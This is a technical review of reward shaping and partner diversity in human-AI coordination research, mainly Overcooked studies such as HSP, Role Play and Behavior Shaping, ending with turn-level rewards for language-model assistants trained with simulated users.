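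But this reward only restates the person's policy, so a designer would have to know how the person plays before calculating it. The lemma also covers only people whose behaviour depends on the current state of the game alone. It doesn't cover someone who gives up on tomatoes after the AI has ruined two soups, unless the state includes that history.

The lemma also does not show that HSP will find the right partner. HSP searches only weighted sums of listed events, and none of those events corresponds to a preference for walking clockwise. Even with the right hidden reward, training may converge to a different equilibrium.

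Yu and colleagues also prove that, for the right distribution of hidden rewards, training with the resulting partners can bring an agent as close as desired to the best possible average score with people. The right distribution depends on how people play, which the designer doesn't know. The proof is also far from practical, because it allows for every policy that can be written with action probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/*K*. With six actions, rewards of up to 20 points and a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing an average score within 20 points of the best requires *K* = 240,000, which allows far more policies than the 36 partners HSP starts from.

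### Scripts and human proxies

Yu and colleagues tested the final agents with scripted partners, which follow simple hand-written rules. They compared HSP with FCP, MEP and Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), another method that trains a pool of partners to behave differently from one another. The table gives average scores per game for some of the scripts.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
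|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: also delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring: leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
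| Asymmetric Advantages: puts onions in pots and delivers | 297.7 | 298.5 | 290.0 | 300.1 |

With the partner that only handles tomatoes, HSP delivered about 14 soups a game and the other agents about one. HSP's advantage in Counter Circuit was smaller but in some ways more impressive, because it coped better with a partner's habit of leaving things on counters even though the weights for that kitchen did not directly reward this habit in any partner. When the partner already played sensibly, as in the last row, HSP had almost no advantage.

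Stage rewards may explain part of the success with tomatoes. In Distant Tomato, the final agent earned points for finishing a tomato soup that its partner had started, but lost points for starting one. It earned 10 points for picking up a tomato if a partly filled pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying a tomato. It earned 5 more for a well-chosen tomato placement and lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. Early in training, adding the last two tomatoes could earn 30 points, more than the soup itself. These stage rewards fell only to half their original size, while those in the other kitchens faded to zero.

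Yu and colleagues say that all the methods used the same stage rewards. If the other agents had the tomato rewards too, they could rarely have earned them, because the trained partners in their pools made onion soup. HSP's partners gave its agent a chance to earn them. But Yu and colleagues did not train HSP in this kitchen without the tomato rewards, so it is unclear how many of the 14 soups depended on them. In several other kitchens, HSP's scores dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues removed its stage rewards.

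HSP's gain with human proxies was small. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 300.3 and 217.1 in the two positions, 3% and 7% better than the best of the other three methods. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it did no better than MEP. Yu and colleagues argue that the proxies are too narrow a test, because real people in recorded games varied more than the proxies in how much of the onion handling and delivering each player did. This objection is fair, and it is one reason they also ran a study with 60 volunteers. Another possible explanation for the small gain is that people in a kitchen with only onions simply try to deliver soup, which would leave little for a hidden reward to add.

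Ordinary improvements in training made a much bigger difference. The new version of MEP had a memory and a larger pool of partners, and it learned from games with many partners at once. In Counter Circuit, it scored 108.8 and 111.1 without any hidden rewards, while the best published scores with the same proxies had been 54.5 and 55.8.

The composition of the pool also matters, though its effect is hard to explain. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 hidden-reward partners and added the 18 from MEP, the score in Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139. They concluded that near-duplicates harm training and that MEP partners help. But training with the same 36 partners alone gave a score of about 158, so duplicates can't fully explain the drop.

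### One policy with many roles

*Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pool of partners with a single policy that can play many roles. A role marks each kitchen event as "like", "neutral" or "hate", which adds a positive reward, nothing or a negative reward to the task reward. The policy receives its role as an input, so changing the role changes how it plays. A second network predicts the partner's role from observations of the game, and the policy uses this prediction to choose its actions.

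Every role keeps the full task reward, so these partners are less extreme than some of HSP's. A partner penalized 10 points per delivery, for example, still gains overall from delivering a 20-point soup. The Role Play agent scored higher than HSP with scripted partners in a version of Counter Circuit with onions and tomatoes, although scores with some partners varied widely from game to game.

Long and colleagues also offer a guarantee for partners that resemble one of the roles. If the partner's probability of taking each action is within a proportion ε of the role's, the agent's expected reward changes by at most about ε times the length of the game. Over 400 steps, that limit is 40% for a difference of 0.1% and 400% for a difference of 1%. People differ from simulated roles by far more than that, so the evidence for Role Play comes from its test results rather than from this guarantee.

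### The same soup with different stage rewards

HSP and Role Play vary what the partner is trying to achieve. Powell and colleagues instead study partners who share the task reward but were trained with different stage rewards. These stage rewards have six features, each with a weight between 0 and 10: putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up a soup, and being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup.

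They choose ten sets of weights in one of four ways:

- Random selection draws every weight independently.
- A stratified grid divides the range of each weight into ten equal bands and uses each band once, so that the ten sets cover low, middle and high values of every feature.
- A small neural network learns from 41 earlier training results to predict the task reward from the weights. It then rates 1,000 random sets, and the best ten go forward.
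- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the same 41 results and the code of the game, and proposes ten sets that should perform well and lead to different behaviour.

For each set of weights, Powell and colleagues use TrajeDi to train a group of agents and one agent that learns a best response to the whole group. The ten resulting best-response agents jointly control a single cook, which at every step takes whichever action gets the most votes. One baseline is a single TrajeDi agent trained with a standard set of weights. The other uses the same voting method with ten such agents, all trained with that standard set.

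The test partners learned with MAPPO, using randomly chosen weights that the voting agents had not seen. The table gives the average task reward.

| Kitchen | One agent | Ten votes, same weights | Ten votes, random weights | Ten votes, best method | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 (grid) | 26.8 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 59.3 (network) | 14.8 |
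| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 78.5 (network) | 24.9 |

In Random3, voting alone raised the score from 20.6 to 67.4, and varying the weights as well raised it to 131.4. Voting accounted for 42% of the total gain of 110.8 points, compared with 48% in Random0_Medium and 24% in Unident_S.

Powell and colleagues understate the effect of voting when they describe it as an improvement of about 40% to 70%. Their task scores imply improvements of 227%, 141% and 59%. The smaller figures seem to measure how far the single agent falls below the voting agents. In Random3, for example, the single agent scored 20.6, about 69% less than the voting agents' 67.4. Measured from the single agent's score, the improvement is 227%.

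Voting probably helps because one agent's failure no longer stops the cook. If each of the ten agents independently had a 30% chance of getting stuck in a given situation, more than half would be stuck at once only about 5% of the time. Agents trained the same way are likely to get stuck in the same situations, so the real benefit would be smaller. Agents trained on different stage rewards probably fail in more varied ways, which would make their votes more useful.

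Some of the remaining gain comes from the quality of the weights rather than their variety. The neural network chose weights with high predicted performance, and they covered only 63% of the available range, compared with 97% for the grid. It still beat the grid in two of the three kitchens, although only narrowly in Random0_Medium. Random weights are a better test of variety because they involve no search for good rewards, and they beat voting agents that all used the standard weights by 27%, 36% and 51%. But the standard weights may be worse than typical random ones, so even this gain may not come from variety alone. A useful control would be ten voting agents all trained on the single best set of weights.

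The results also show why success has to be measured by the task reward. Of the four methods tested in Random0_Medium, using the weights the language model chose led to the highest reward when stage rewards were included (146.1) but the lowest task reward (47.1).

### Why HSP did badly

In these tests HSP scored far lower than the voting agents, but about the same as the single TrajeDi agent. Powell and colleagues compared a vote among ten agents with a single HSP agent, and did not report a vote among ten HSP agents. In Random3, voting multiplied the single TrajeDi agent's score by about 3.3. The same multiplier would have raised HSP's score from 26.8 to about 88, which is higher than the score for voting with the same weights and close to the score for voting with random weights. Voting might not help HSP as much, however.

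HSP was also designed for a different test. Some of its training partners avoid delivering soup, and learning to work around them may be of little use with test partners who all learned to make soup. When Wang and colleagues tested agents with partners who had different hidden rewards, HSP outscored MEP in all five kitchens. Yu and colleagues found that HSP training became unstable, and failed altogether in three kitchens, when the agent learned from too few games at a time.

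HSP ensures diversity when it selects partners by their event counts, although Powell and colleagues suggest as another weakness that it relies on purely random weights and does nothing to ensure diversity. Its selection step favours partners that behave differently, whereas the grid selects for different weights.

No people took part in Powell and colleagues' experiment. The test partners' stage rewards used the same kinds of features as the agents' own, which makes the partners a good stand-in for another developer's agents. It is less clear that they resemble a person, who may not care about standing near a pot but may dislike being rushed.

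### Unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar situations is a rival explanation for failures with strangers. In their simplest example, a guessing game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal.

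Bob can always be right, whichever button Alice presses. But if his training partner only pressed button 3, he has seen only bulbs 6 and 7, and he doesn't know what to do when a stranger presses button 5 and bulb 10 or 11 lights up. Pairs trained by self-play failed with strangers in this way, while a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with all of them. The players didn't need to agree on anything, and they all had the same reward.

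In the experiment with varied starting states, Gessler and colleagues applied this idea to the kitchen. They had ten agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth state of each game. Each agent then continued to train with copies of itself, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state. They repeated this cycle ten times, with the same total training as for ordinary self-play. No agent learned alongside another, so the agents couldn't develop a shared convention by practising together.

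| Kitchen | Cross-play score, ordinary self-play | Cross-play score, varied starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

No pairing failed completely after the change. The remaining gap in Coordination Ring was partly due to higher self-play scores, which had risen from 214 to 269. Some agents had found faster routines worth about 300 points.

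These agents all had the same task and stage rewards, so mismatched rewards can't explain why they failed with one another at first. This makes the results for varied rewards harder to interpret. Training with a partner that prefers tomatoes teaches the agent that some people prefer them, but also shows it pots with tomatoes in them, which an agent trained only with onion cooks would never have seen. The benefit of varied rewards may therefore come from exposure to unfamiliar situations rather than from learning about preferences. The large gain from voting with the same weights fits this explanation, because it came without any change in the rewards. The results from Powell and colleagues fit it too, because they trained each agent only with partners that shared its stage rewards, so none learned to deal with a partner whose stage rewards were different.

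Familiarity with the states isn't always enough, however. Gessler and colleagues also built kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and a wrong delivery loses 20 points. Self-play agents learned private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. An agent can see an onion there many times without learning what an unfamiliar partner means by it. In one of these kitchens, agents with varied starting states scored 156 with copies of themselves but −17 with each other.

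Gessler and colleagues add that partners trained by other methods differ more in skill and strategy than agents trained by the same method, and people are likely to differ at least as much. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an additional problem when the partner has a different goal.

### How to separate the two explanations

The value of an AI's action *a* in state *s* depends on what its partner does at the same time:

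$$Q(s,a)=\sum_b \pi_p(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)$$

Here *b* is the partner's action and π_p(*b*|*s*) is the probability that the partner takes it in state *s*. An agent has poor estimates of *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*), the value of each pair of actions, when the state is unfamiliar. In a familiar state, its estimates may be good, but it may rely on the wrong probabilities because its training partners behaved differently there.

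Both problems can occur in Distant Tomato. A pot with two tomatoes is an unfamiliar state for an agent trained only with onion cooks. The agent could learn to add a third tomato by practising with copies of itself from that starting point. A pot with one onion is familiar, but the agent has only trained with partners who add more onions. A tomato lover might add a tomato instead, and practice with copies would not prepare the agent for that.

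An experiment could separate the two by training four groups of agents:

| | Ordinary starting states | Starting states saved from group C's games |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with the agent's own rewards | Group A | Group B |
| Partners with different rewards | Group C | Group D |

All four groups would then play with new partners whose rewards differ from those in training. If unfamiliar states are the only problem, group B should do as well as group C, even though it never trained with partners that had a different reward. If mismatched rewards are a problem in themselves, group C should do better than group B. Group D would show whether varied starting states still help an agent that has trained with varied partners.

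The designer would have to save states from throughout group C's games and train both groups for the same length of time. The agents should play individually, since voting would hide the difference, and they should all have the same stage rewards, so that only their partners' rewards vary.

A further test could start games from states that groups B and C had both visited often and compare their scores over the next few steps, before the game reaches less familiar states. If group B still did worse, lack of practice in those states would be an unlikely explanation. The whole experiment would take fairly little compute in the standard kitchens. Gessler and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million time steps, a tenth of what Yu and colleagues used for a final agent.

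## Experiments with human participants

Human partners adapt to the AI as they play and can report what they think of it, so experiments with people can measure things that simulations miss. Most of these experiments compare whole training methods, which differ in more than their stage rewards. One comes much closer to testing the reward itself, because its participants set the AI's event rewards.

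### Practice with a model of human play

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent. The first kind was trained by self-play. The second was trained by population-based training, in which agents practise with each other and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst. The third was trained with the imitation model of human play as its partner.

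The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it also earned more with a person than two people earned together.

In Coordination Ring, the agents without human data usually acted as if their partner would move in one direction during each part of the task. They kept walking into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model also stuck to the shorter path when taking a dish to a soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

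Carroll and colleagues also checked how well each policy predicted what people did in these games. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted human play poorly, and the imitation models did much better. This supports the idea that the successful agent had practised with a more realistic partner. The imitation model's randomness may also have helped by leading the agent into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should have provided variety too and had not helped. Gessler and colleagues' later results with varied starting states make this explanation harder to dismiss.

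The experiment varied the training partner but not the stage rewards, so it can't show whether the usual rewards for onions and dishes suit human partners.

### Free play and playing for points

Yu and colleagues tested HSP, whose agent trains with partners that have hidden rewards, on 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. Twelve people played in each of five kitchens, each with four agents. They first played freely, with no time limit, and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They then played 24 games for the highest possible score, three in each position with each agent.

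The agents moved at roughly human speed because Yu and colleagues made them wait seven time steps before every action. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable with faster agents that left them little to do. The table gives average scores from the second stage.

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
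| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP's largest advantage was in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 382.5 points. HSP took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents took between 1.3 and 2.0. Participants complained that those agents ignored the middle pot even when a person was trying to use it. In this kitchen, Yu and colleagues gave all four final agents the same stage rewards, 3 points for a dish and 5 for a finished soup, and reduced them to zero during training. HSP's advantage therefore probably came from its training partners and the rewards those partners received.

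In Counter Circuit with human participants, HSP scored 21 points more than MEP, or about one extra soup per game, and passed more onions over the counter. Tests with human proxies had shown no such advantage.

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, HSP's agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game, which no other agent ever did. Participants commonly agreed that it was the best partner there. Yet it had the lowest average score, though the differences were small compared with the variation between games. People playing for a high score have little reason to make tomato soup, so the agent's skill with tomatoes may not have earned many points. As in the scripted tests, some of that skill may have come from the tomato stage rewards.

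The most common complaint in Coordination Ring was about blocking. FCP and TrajeDi agents tended to pick up a dish as soon as one pot was full and wait beside it, without taking a detour or giving way when a person needed to pass. HSP's agent was the only one that made way. All of these agents received 3 points for picking up a dish during training, so the reward may have contributed to the habit, but it can't explain the difference between the agents.

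### Blocked paths and stubborn agents

Wang and colleagues recruited 36 people to play Coordination Ring with CooT, their adaptive agent, and with MEP, HSP and the simpler imitation agent, BC (behaviour cloning). Each person played eight games in a row with each agent. The agents came in random order, and participants did not know which method had produced each one.

| Agent | Stage rewards in its own training | Score with simulated partners | Score with people | Rating for collaboration | Chosen as best |
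|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | No | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| MEP | Yes | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| BC | No | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| HSP | Yes | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |

Scores with simulated partners poorly predicted scores with people. HSP scored highest with the simulated partners but lowest with people. BC scored lowest with the simulated partners but beat HSP by half a soup with people. Unlike people, the simulated partners could not adapt to the agent.

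Wang and colleagues think their comparisons give MEP and HSP an advantage, because those agents trained with stage rewards and CooT did not. This assumes that stage rewards help. They greatly helped both methods with simulated partners in this kitchen, but the human experiment cannot show whether they helped with people. The two agents with stage rewards differed from each other by 12.5 points, and so did the two without. The averages of the two pairs differed by only 10.5 points, so we cannot tell how much of that difference came from the rewards.

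Participants also wrote 144 comments. Wang and colleagues sorted them with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a researcher checked the results. They counted 21 negative comments about HSP, 19 about BC and 11 about MEP. CooT received 13, even though it was the favourite of half the participants. Nine people mentioned that CooT adapted to them, compared with three to five for each of the other agents.

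Many complaints were about blocking and stubbornness. One participant and CooT often stood looking at each other for a long time. Another said CooT did nothing for a while after the participant took the soup it was about to collect. Three said CooT would not add an onion to a pot that already had some, and one of them said the same about HSP, which had trained with stage rewards. Several people complained that CooT or BC picked up dishes when no soup was ready, although neither agent had received a reward for dishes. The agents may have copied this habit from the recorded games. The complaints don't clearly separate agents trained with stage rewards from those trained without them.

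### Letting people set the rewards

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained a single policy whose behaviour a person can change by adjusting its event rewards. Their method, Behavior Shaping, adds three rewards to the task reward:

$$r_i' = r_{\text{task}} + \omega_1 d_i + \omega_2 o_i + \omega_3 p_i$$

Here *d* is 1 when agent *i* delivers a soup, *o* is 1 when it puts an onion in a pot, and *p* is 1 when it puts a soup in a dish. Each is 0 otherwise. Each agent sees its own three weights, ω. Before every training game, a program draws new weights for both agents from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

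The policy trains with a copy of itself. The two copies usually have different reward weights and neither sees the other's, so each agent practises with a partner whose reward is hidden, as in HSP. A single network can play many kinds of partner, as in Role Play.

These event rewards are much larger than usual. Both agents earn 1 point when a soup is delivered, so an agent with an onion weight of 1 earns three times as much for adding three onions as for the soup. With an onion weight of −1, it loses 3 points by adding all three onions and is better off leaving most of them to its partner. The rewards also never fade, so the agent continues to behave according to its weights after training, which lets a person control it.

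In the first experiment, 59 people compared the Behavior Shaping agent, with all its weights set to zero, to an ordinary self-play agent. Twice in every kitchen, they played 45 seconds with each agent and then chose which they preferred. The Behavior Shaping agent scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. Both agents learned with PPO. McDonald and Gonzalez had tuned its settings for the self-play agent, which if anything gave that agent an advantage.

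The main difference in training was therefore the random event rewards. But those rewards changed both the partner's behaviour and the agent's goals, and McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the improvement to more varied partners. To separate these effects, they could train an agent whose own weights are always zero with partners whose weights still vary. That agent would also get more practice at the setting used in the test, since three random weights all fall within 0.5 of zero in only about 6% of games.

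The exception was Forced Coordination, where the person passes supplies to the AI and the AI does everything else. A cook in the person's position cannot add onions to the pot, fill a dish or deliver, so its reward weights had no effect during training. The AI had therefore practised with suppliers who all had much the same incentives. Making a complete soup was worth 1 + ω₁ + 3ω₂ + ω₃ to the AI, which is negative for about 38% of random draws of the weights. In those games, the AI earned more reward by making no soup than by making a complete one, and its partner had little chance to learn how to be a good supplier.

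In the second experiment, 116 people used the controls. Each played in two kitchens and received a bonus for every soup delivered. For each of two jobs, adding onions and delivering soup (including plating), they could encourage the partner (a weight of 1), discourage it (−1) or stay neutral (0). In each kitchen, people played three games with a partner they controlled, three with a partner whose settings were random but visible, and three with one whose settings were random and hidden. They then chose one kind of partner for a tenth game.

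After each game, participants rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for a partner with hidden settings, after accounting for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves. The last row shows how much the rating changed with each extra soup.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings, visible | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
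| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

At the same score, being able to control the partner raised ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment about as much as one extra soup did. Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable, but didn't make it significantly more enjoyable. For the last game, people in all five kitchens were also more likely to choose the partner they could control.

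People also rated effectiveness and enjoyment higher when they felt that the partner had followed its settings, and this link was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. However, the same person made all three judgments after the same game, so people who had enjoyed a game may have been more generous about how well the AI followed instructions.

When people chose the settings for the last game in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings led to equal or higher scores. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a sign that people value a predictable partner. Another explanation is that people wanted a job of their own. They also had only three practice games in each kitchen to explore nine combinations, so they may not have known which settings led to the highest scores. In Forced Coordination,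 where the AI has to do both jobs, most people encouraged both.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the reward, because in the games with random settings only the event rewards differed, while the network, algorithm and training stayed the same. However, only about six people per kitchen tested each combination in each condition, and McDonald and Gonzalez used the scores mainly to interpret people's choices. The AI was also still acting on its event rewards during the games, whereas a stage reward normally fades before anyone plays with the agent. The results are therefore about an AI with lasting preferences, not about habits left over from training.

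Still, the choices in the last game cast some doubt on the idea of a single good set of stage rewards. A designer who fixes the weights also chooses a division of labour, and people in this experiment didn't all want the same one.

### High scores without much cooperation

In Counter Circuit, a team can score well even if the AI stands still. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measured interdependence, which is how often one partner's action makes the other's possible. They describe every action by its preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and its effects. Two actions by different partners are interdependent if

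$$\text{add}(a_{\text{giver}}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_{\text{receiver}})$$

where "add" is the set of facts that the first action makes true and "pre" is the set of preconditions for the second. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes it true that there is an onion there, and the partner needs this to be true to pick it up.

An interdependence counts as constructive if it meets two conditions. The object must contribute to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a soup. The object also must not return unchanged to the giver or go to a receiver who already held it in the same state. The second condition excludes the pointless passing back and forth that the hand-off bonus in *Beyond Partner Diversity* seems to have encouraged. The metric only counts help that involves an object, so it misses actions such as stepping out of someone's way.

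Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, including five for a pilot study, to play with agents trained by FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, another method that first builds a set of partners and then trains an agent with them. The students played in Forced Coordination, where the partners have to cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. The last column shows how often the AI failed to use an opportunity the person had created, such as by leaving an onion on the counter.

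| Agent | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | Opportunities ignored in Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the task reward is a good measure of cooperation only when the task requires cooperation.

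The first half of this conclusion is less informative than it looks. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so every 20 points require four interdependencies. Dividing the average scores by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the measured values. The metric adds little in this kitchen because the layout guarantees the relationship.

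In Counter Circuit, COLE's teams made the most soup but had only about one constructive interdependence for every two soups, while FCP's teams made the least and had almost one per soup. More interdependence per soup therefore does not always mean a better team. The share of ignored opportunities may also overstate how unhelpful the agents were, because people sometimes put an onion down without meaning to pass it.

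Biswas and colleagues also tested the agents with a scripted cook that passes onions over the counter. HSP's agent ignored every onion and scored zero. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results in the same kitchen, where HSP did well with a script that leaves onions on counters and was the best agent at passing onions with people. HSP also beat MEP by 21 points in Yu and colleagues' human games there, but trailed it by 9 in Biswas and colleagues' study. The scripts differed, and the trained agents may have too, so a method's results in one study may not carry over to another.

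Finally, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million time steps with and without the second term. With it, constructive interdependence rose steadily during training, while the task reward stayed about the same. Without it, constructive interdependence hardly changed.

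Biswas and colleagues changed the reward and kept the algorithm the same, but they report no games between the resulting agents and people. Agents trained with the new reward could work badly with some people. For example, an agent that has learned to pass onions to a responsive simulated partner might keep leaving them on the counter for a person who prefers to fetch their own.

### Paying the human for a step

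Experimenters can also change the person's reward. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, studied people who receive advice from an AI and can either accept it or work out the answer themselves. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working alone costs an effort λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*_AI and the person with probability *P*_H, a person who wants to maximise their own reward accepts the advice when

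$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Because of the last term, a perfectly rational person will sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny. Someone who is right 80% of the time will then accept advice that is right only 64% of the time. A bonus θ for solving the problem alone and getting it right changes the condition to

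$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} + \frac{\theta P_{\text{H}}-\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

The last term disappears when θ = λ/*P*_H, which is 1.25 pence in this example.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. All three payment schemes paid at most £1.80.

| Scheme | Correct answer | Extra for solving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
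| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p on images where the AI's confidence was low |

The dynamic bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the team's performance. The static bonus led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of performance. This is because, in the model, the person in the example earns more under the static scheme by working alone (an average of 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence) than by accepting advice that is always right (3 pence).

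A flat payment for a step can thus mislead a person much as it misleads an artificial learner. The static bonus resembles the 3 points for working alone in the earlier game with two cooks. But classifying images involves a series of separate decisions, and the AI only gives advice, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a payment for each onion in a shared kitchen.

The kitchen experiments also gave people different incentives. McDonald and Gonzalez paid a bonus for each soup, while Wang and colleagues paid everyone about 6 to 7 dollars. Yu and colleagues changed the goal from free exploration in the first stage to scoring highly in the second. They collected rankings only in the first stage and scores only in the second, so their results don't show how the change affected the rankings or the scores.

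### Changing only the stage reward

None of these experiments pairs people with agents that differ only in the stage rewards used to train them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies the training partners and environments instead of the rewards. Its human evaluation can help a designer choose training partners and environments, but it doesn't show how large a stage reward, such as the one for an onion, should be.

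A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same algorithm, network, training time and annealing schedule. One group could receive a flat 3 points for each onion, and the other a potential-based reward for onions. Both would practise with the same simulated partners, which would already be fully trained, because in self-play a new reward would change the partner as well as the agent, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

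Each group should contain perhaps ten agents from separate training runs, with participants randomly assigned to agents. With only one agent per reward, the experimenter might compare an agent that happens to move clockwise with one that moves counterclockwise and wrongly attribute the difference in results to the reward for handling onions.

People may score higher with agents trained on one reward because those agents are better at the cooking task overall. The experimenter should compare the two groups of agents once after equal training and again after matching them on their scores with simulated partners that neither group trained with. If people do better with one group only in the first comparison, its reward probably helped mainly by speeding up learning. If they still do better with that group in the second comparison, the reward probably changed how well the agents work with people.

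Participants should all receive the same instructions and pay, and should not know which reward their agent was trained with. The experimenter should analyse the first game separately from later ones, because people adapt as they play. Useful measures besides the score include blocked moves, onions that never become soup, dishes fetched too early and each partner's share of the work.

The experiment would need more people than some of these studies had in each kitchen. In Yu and colleagues' Counter Circuit games, scores for each agent typically had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that much variation and one game per person, the experiment would need about 31 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one soup, and about 120 per group for a difference of half a soup. Differences between training runs would raise both numbers.

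## Language models trained with simulated users

An AI assistant built on a language model often works with a person over many turns. Success can be judged only at the end, when the code runs or the essay is finished. A reward for the final result is therefore sparse, while a reward for each reply serves as a stage reward. Training takes more conversations than people can supply, so a second language model usually plays the user, much as human proxies replace people in Overcooked.

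### A reward for each turn

An early example is *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021), in which a program helped a simulated user search for something such as a hotel. The program received a reward if the dialogue succeeded and a small penalty for every turn. In long dialogues, these signals gave it little guidance about individual replies, so the researchers proposed a turn-level reward that was positive if the program requested a new detail, found a suitable item or correctly answered all the user's questions about it, and negative otherwise.

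This turn-level reward has the same flaw as a flat reward for onions. A program that asks about price, area and number of stars earns three rewards, even if the area alone would have been enough to complete the search.

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) uses the form of potential-based shaping instead. A second model estimates the probability that the user belongs to their true type, and after each turn the assistant receives the increase in this probability as a reward. If the probability rises from 20% to 50% and then to 90%, the assistant receives 0.3 and then 0.4. The total is 0.7 however many questions it takes to get from 20% to 90%, so extra questions add no reward. But unless the designer subtracts the final 0.9 when the conversation ends, the assistant still has an incentive to find out the user's type, whether or not this helps with the task.

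### Answering or asking

A reward for the best-looking reply can conflict with a reward for the joint result. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with the NLTK software package. One reply provides a complete function immediately, but the function also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user had not asked for. The user later corrects these assumptions, yet the final code is still wrong. The other reply contains no code and asks about the user's preferred method, error handling and whether NLTK is installed. The user answers, and the final code passes every test.

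A language model that judged only the helpfulness of each reply scored the complete function higher. Testing the code gave both replies zero, because the first function was wrong and the second reply had no code to test. CollabLLM's own reward was much higher for the questions, because it also took the next few turns into account:

$$\text{reward}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{task score}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+\text{judge's rating}\big]$$

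Here *m* is the reply, and the expectation is over the ways the conversation might continue after it. Tokens are the pieces of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as interactivity. To estimate the reward, a program continues the conversation with the simulated user for a few turns and scores the result. Most of a question's reward therefore comes from improving the result, although the judge's rating may also reward the question directly.

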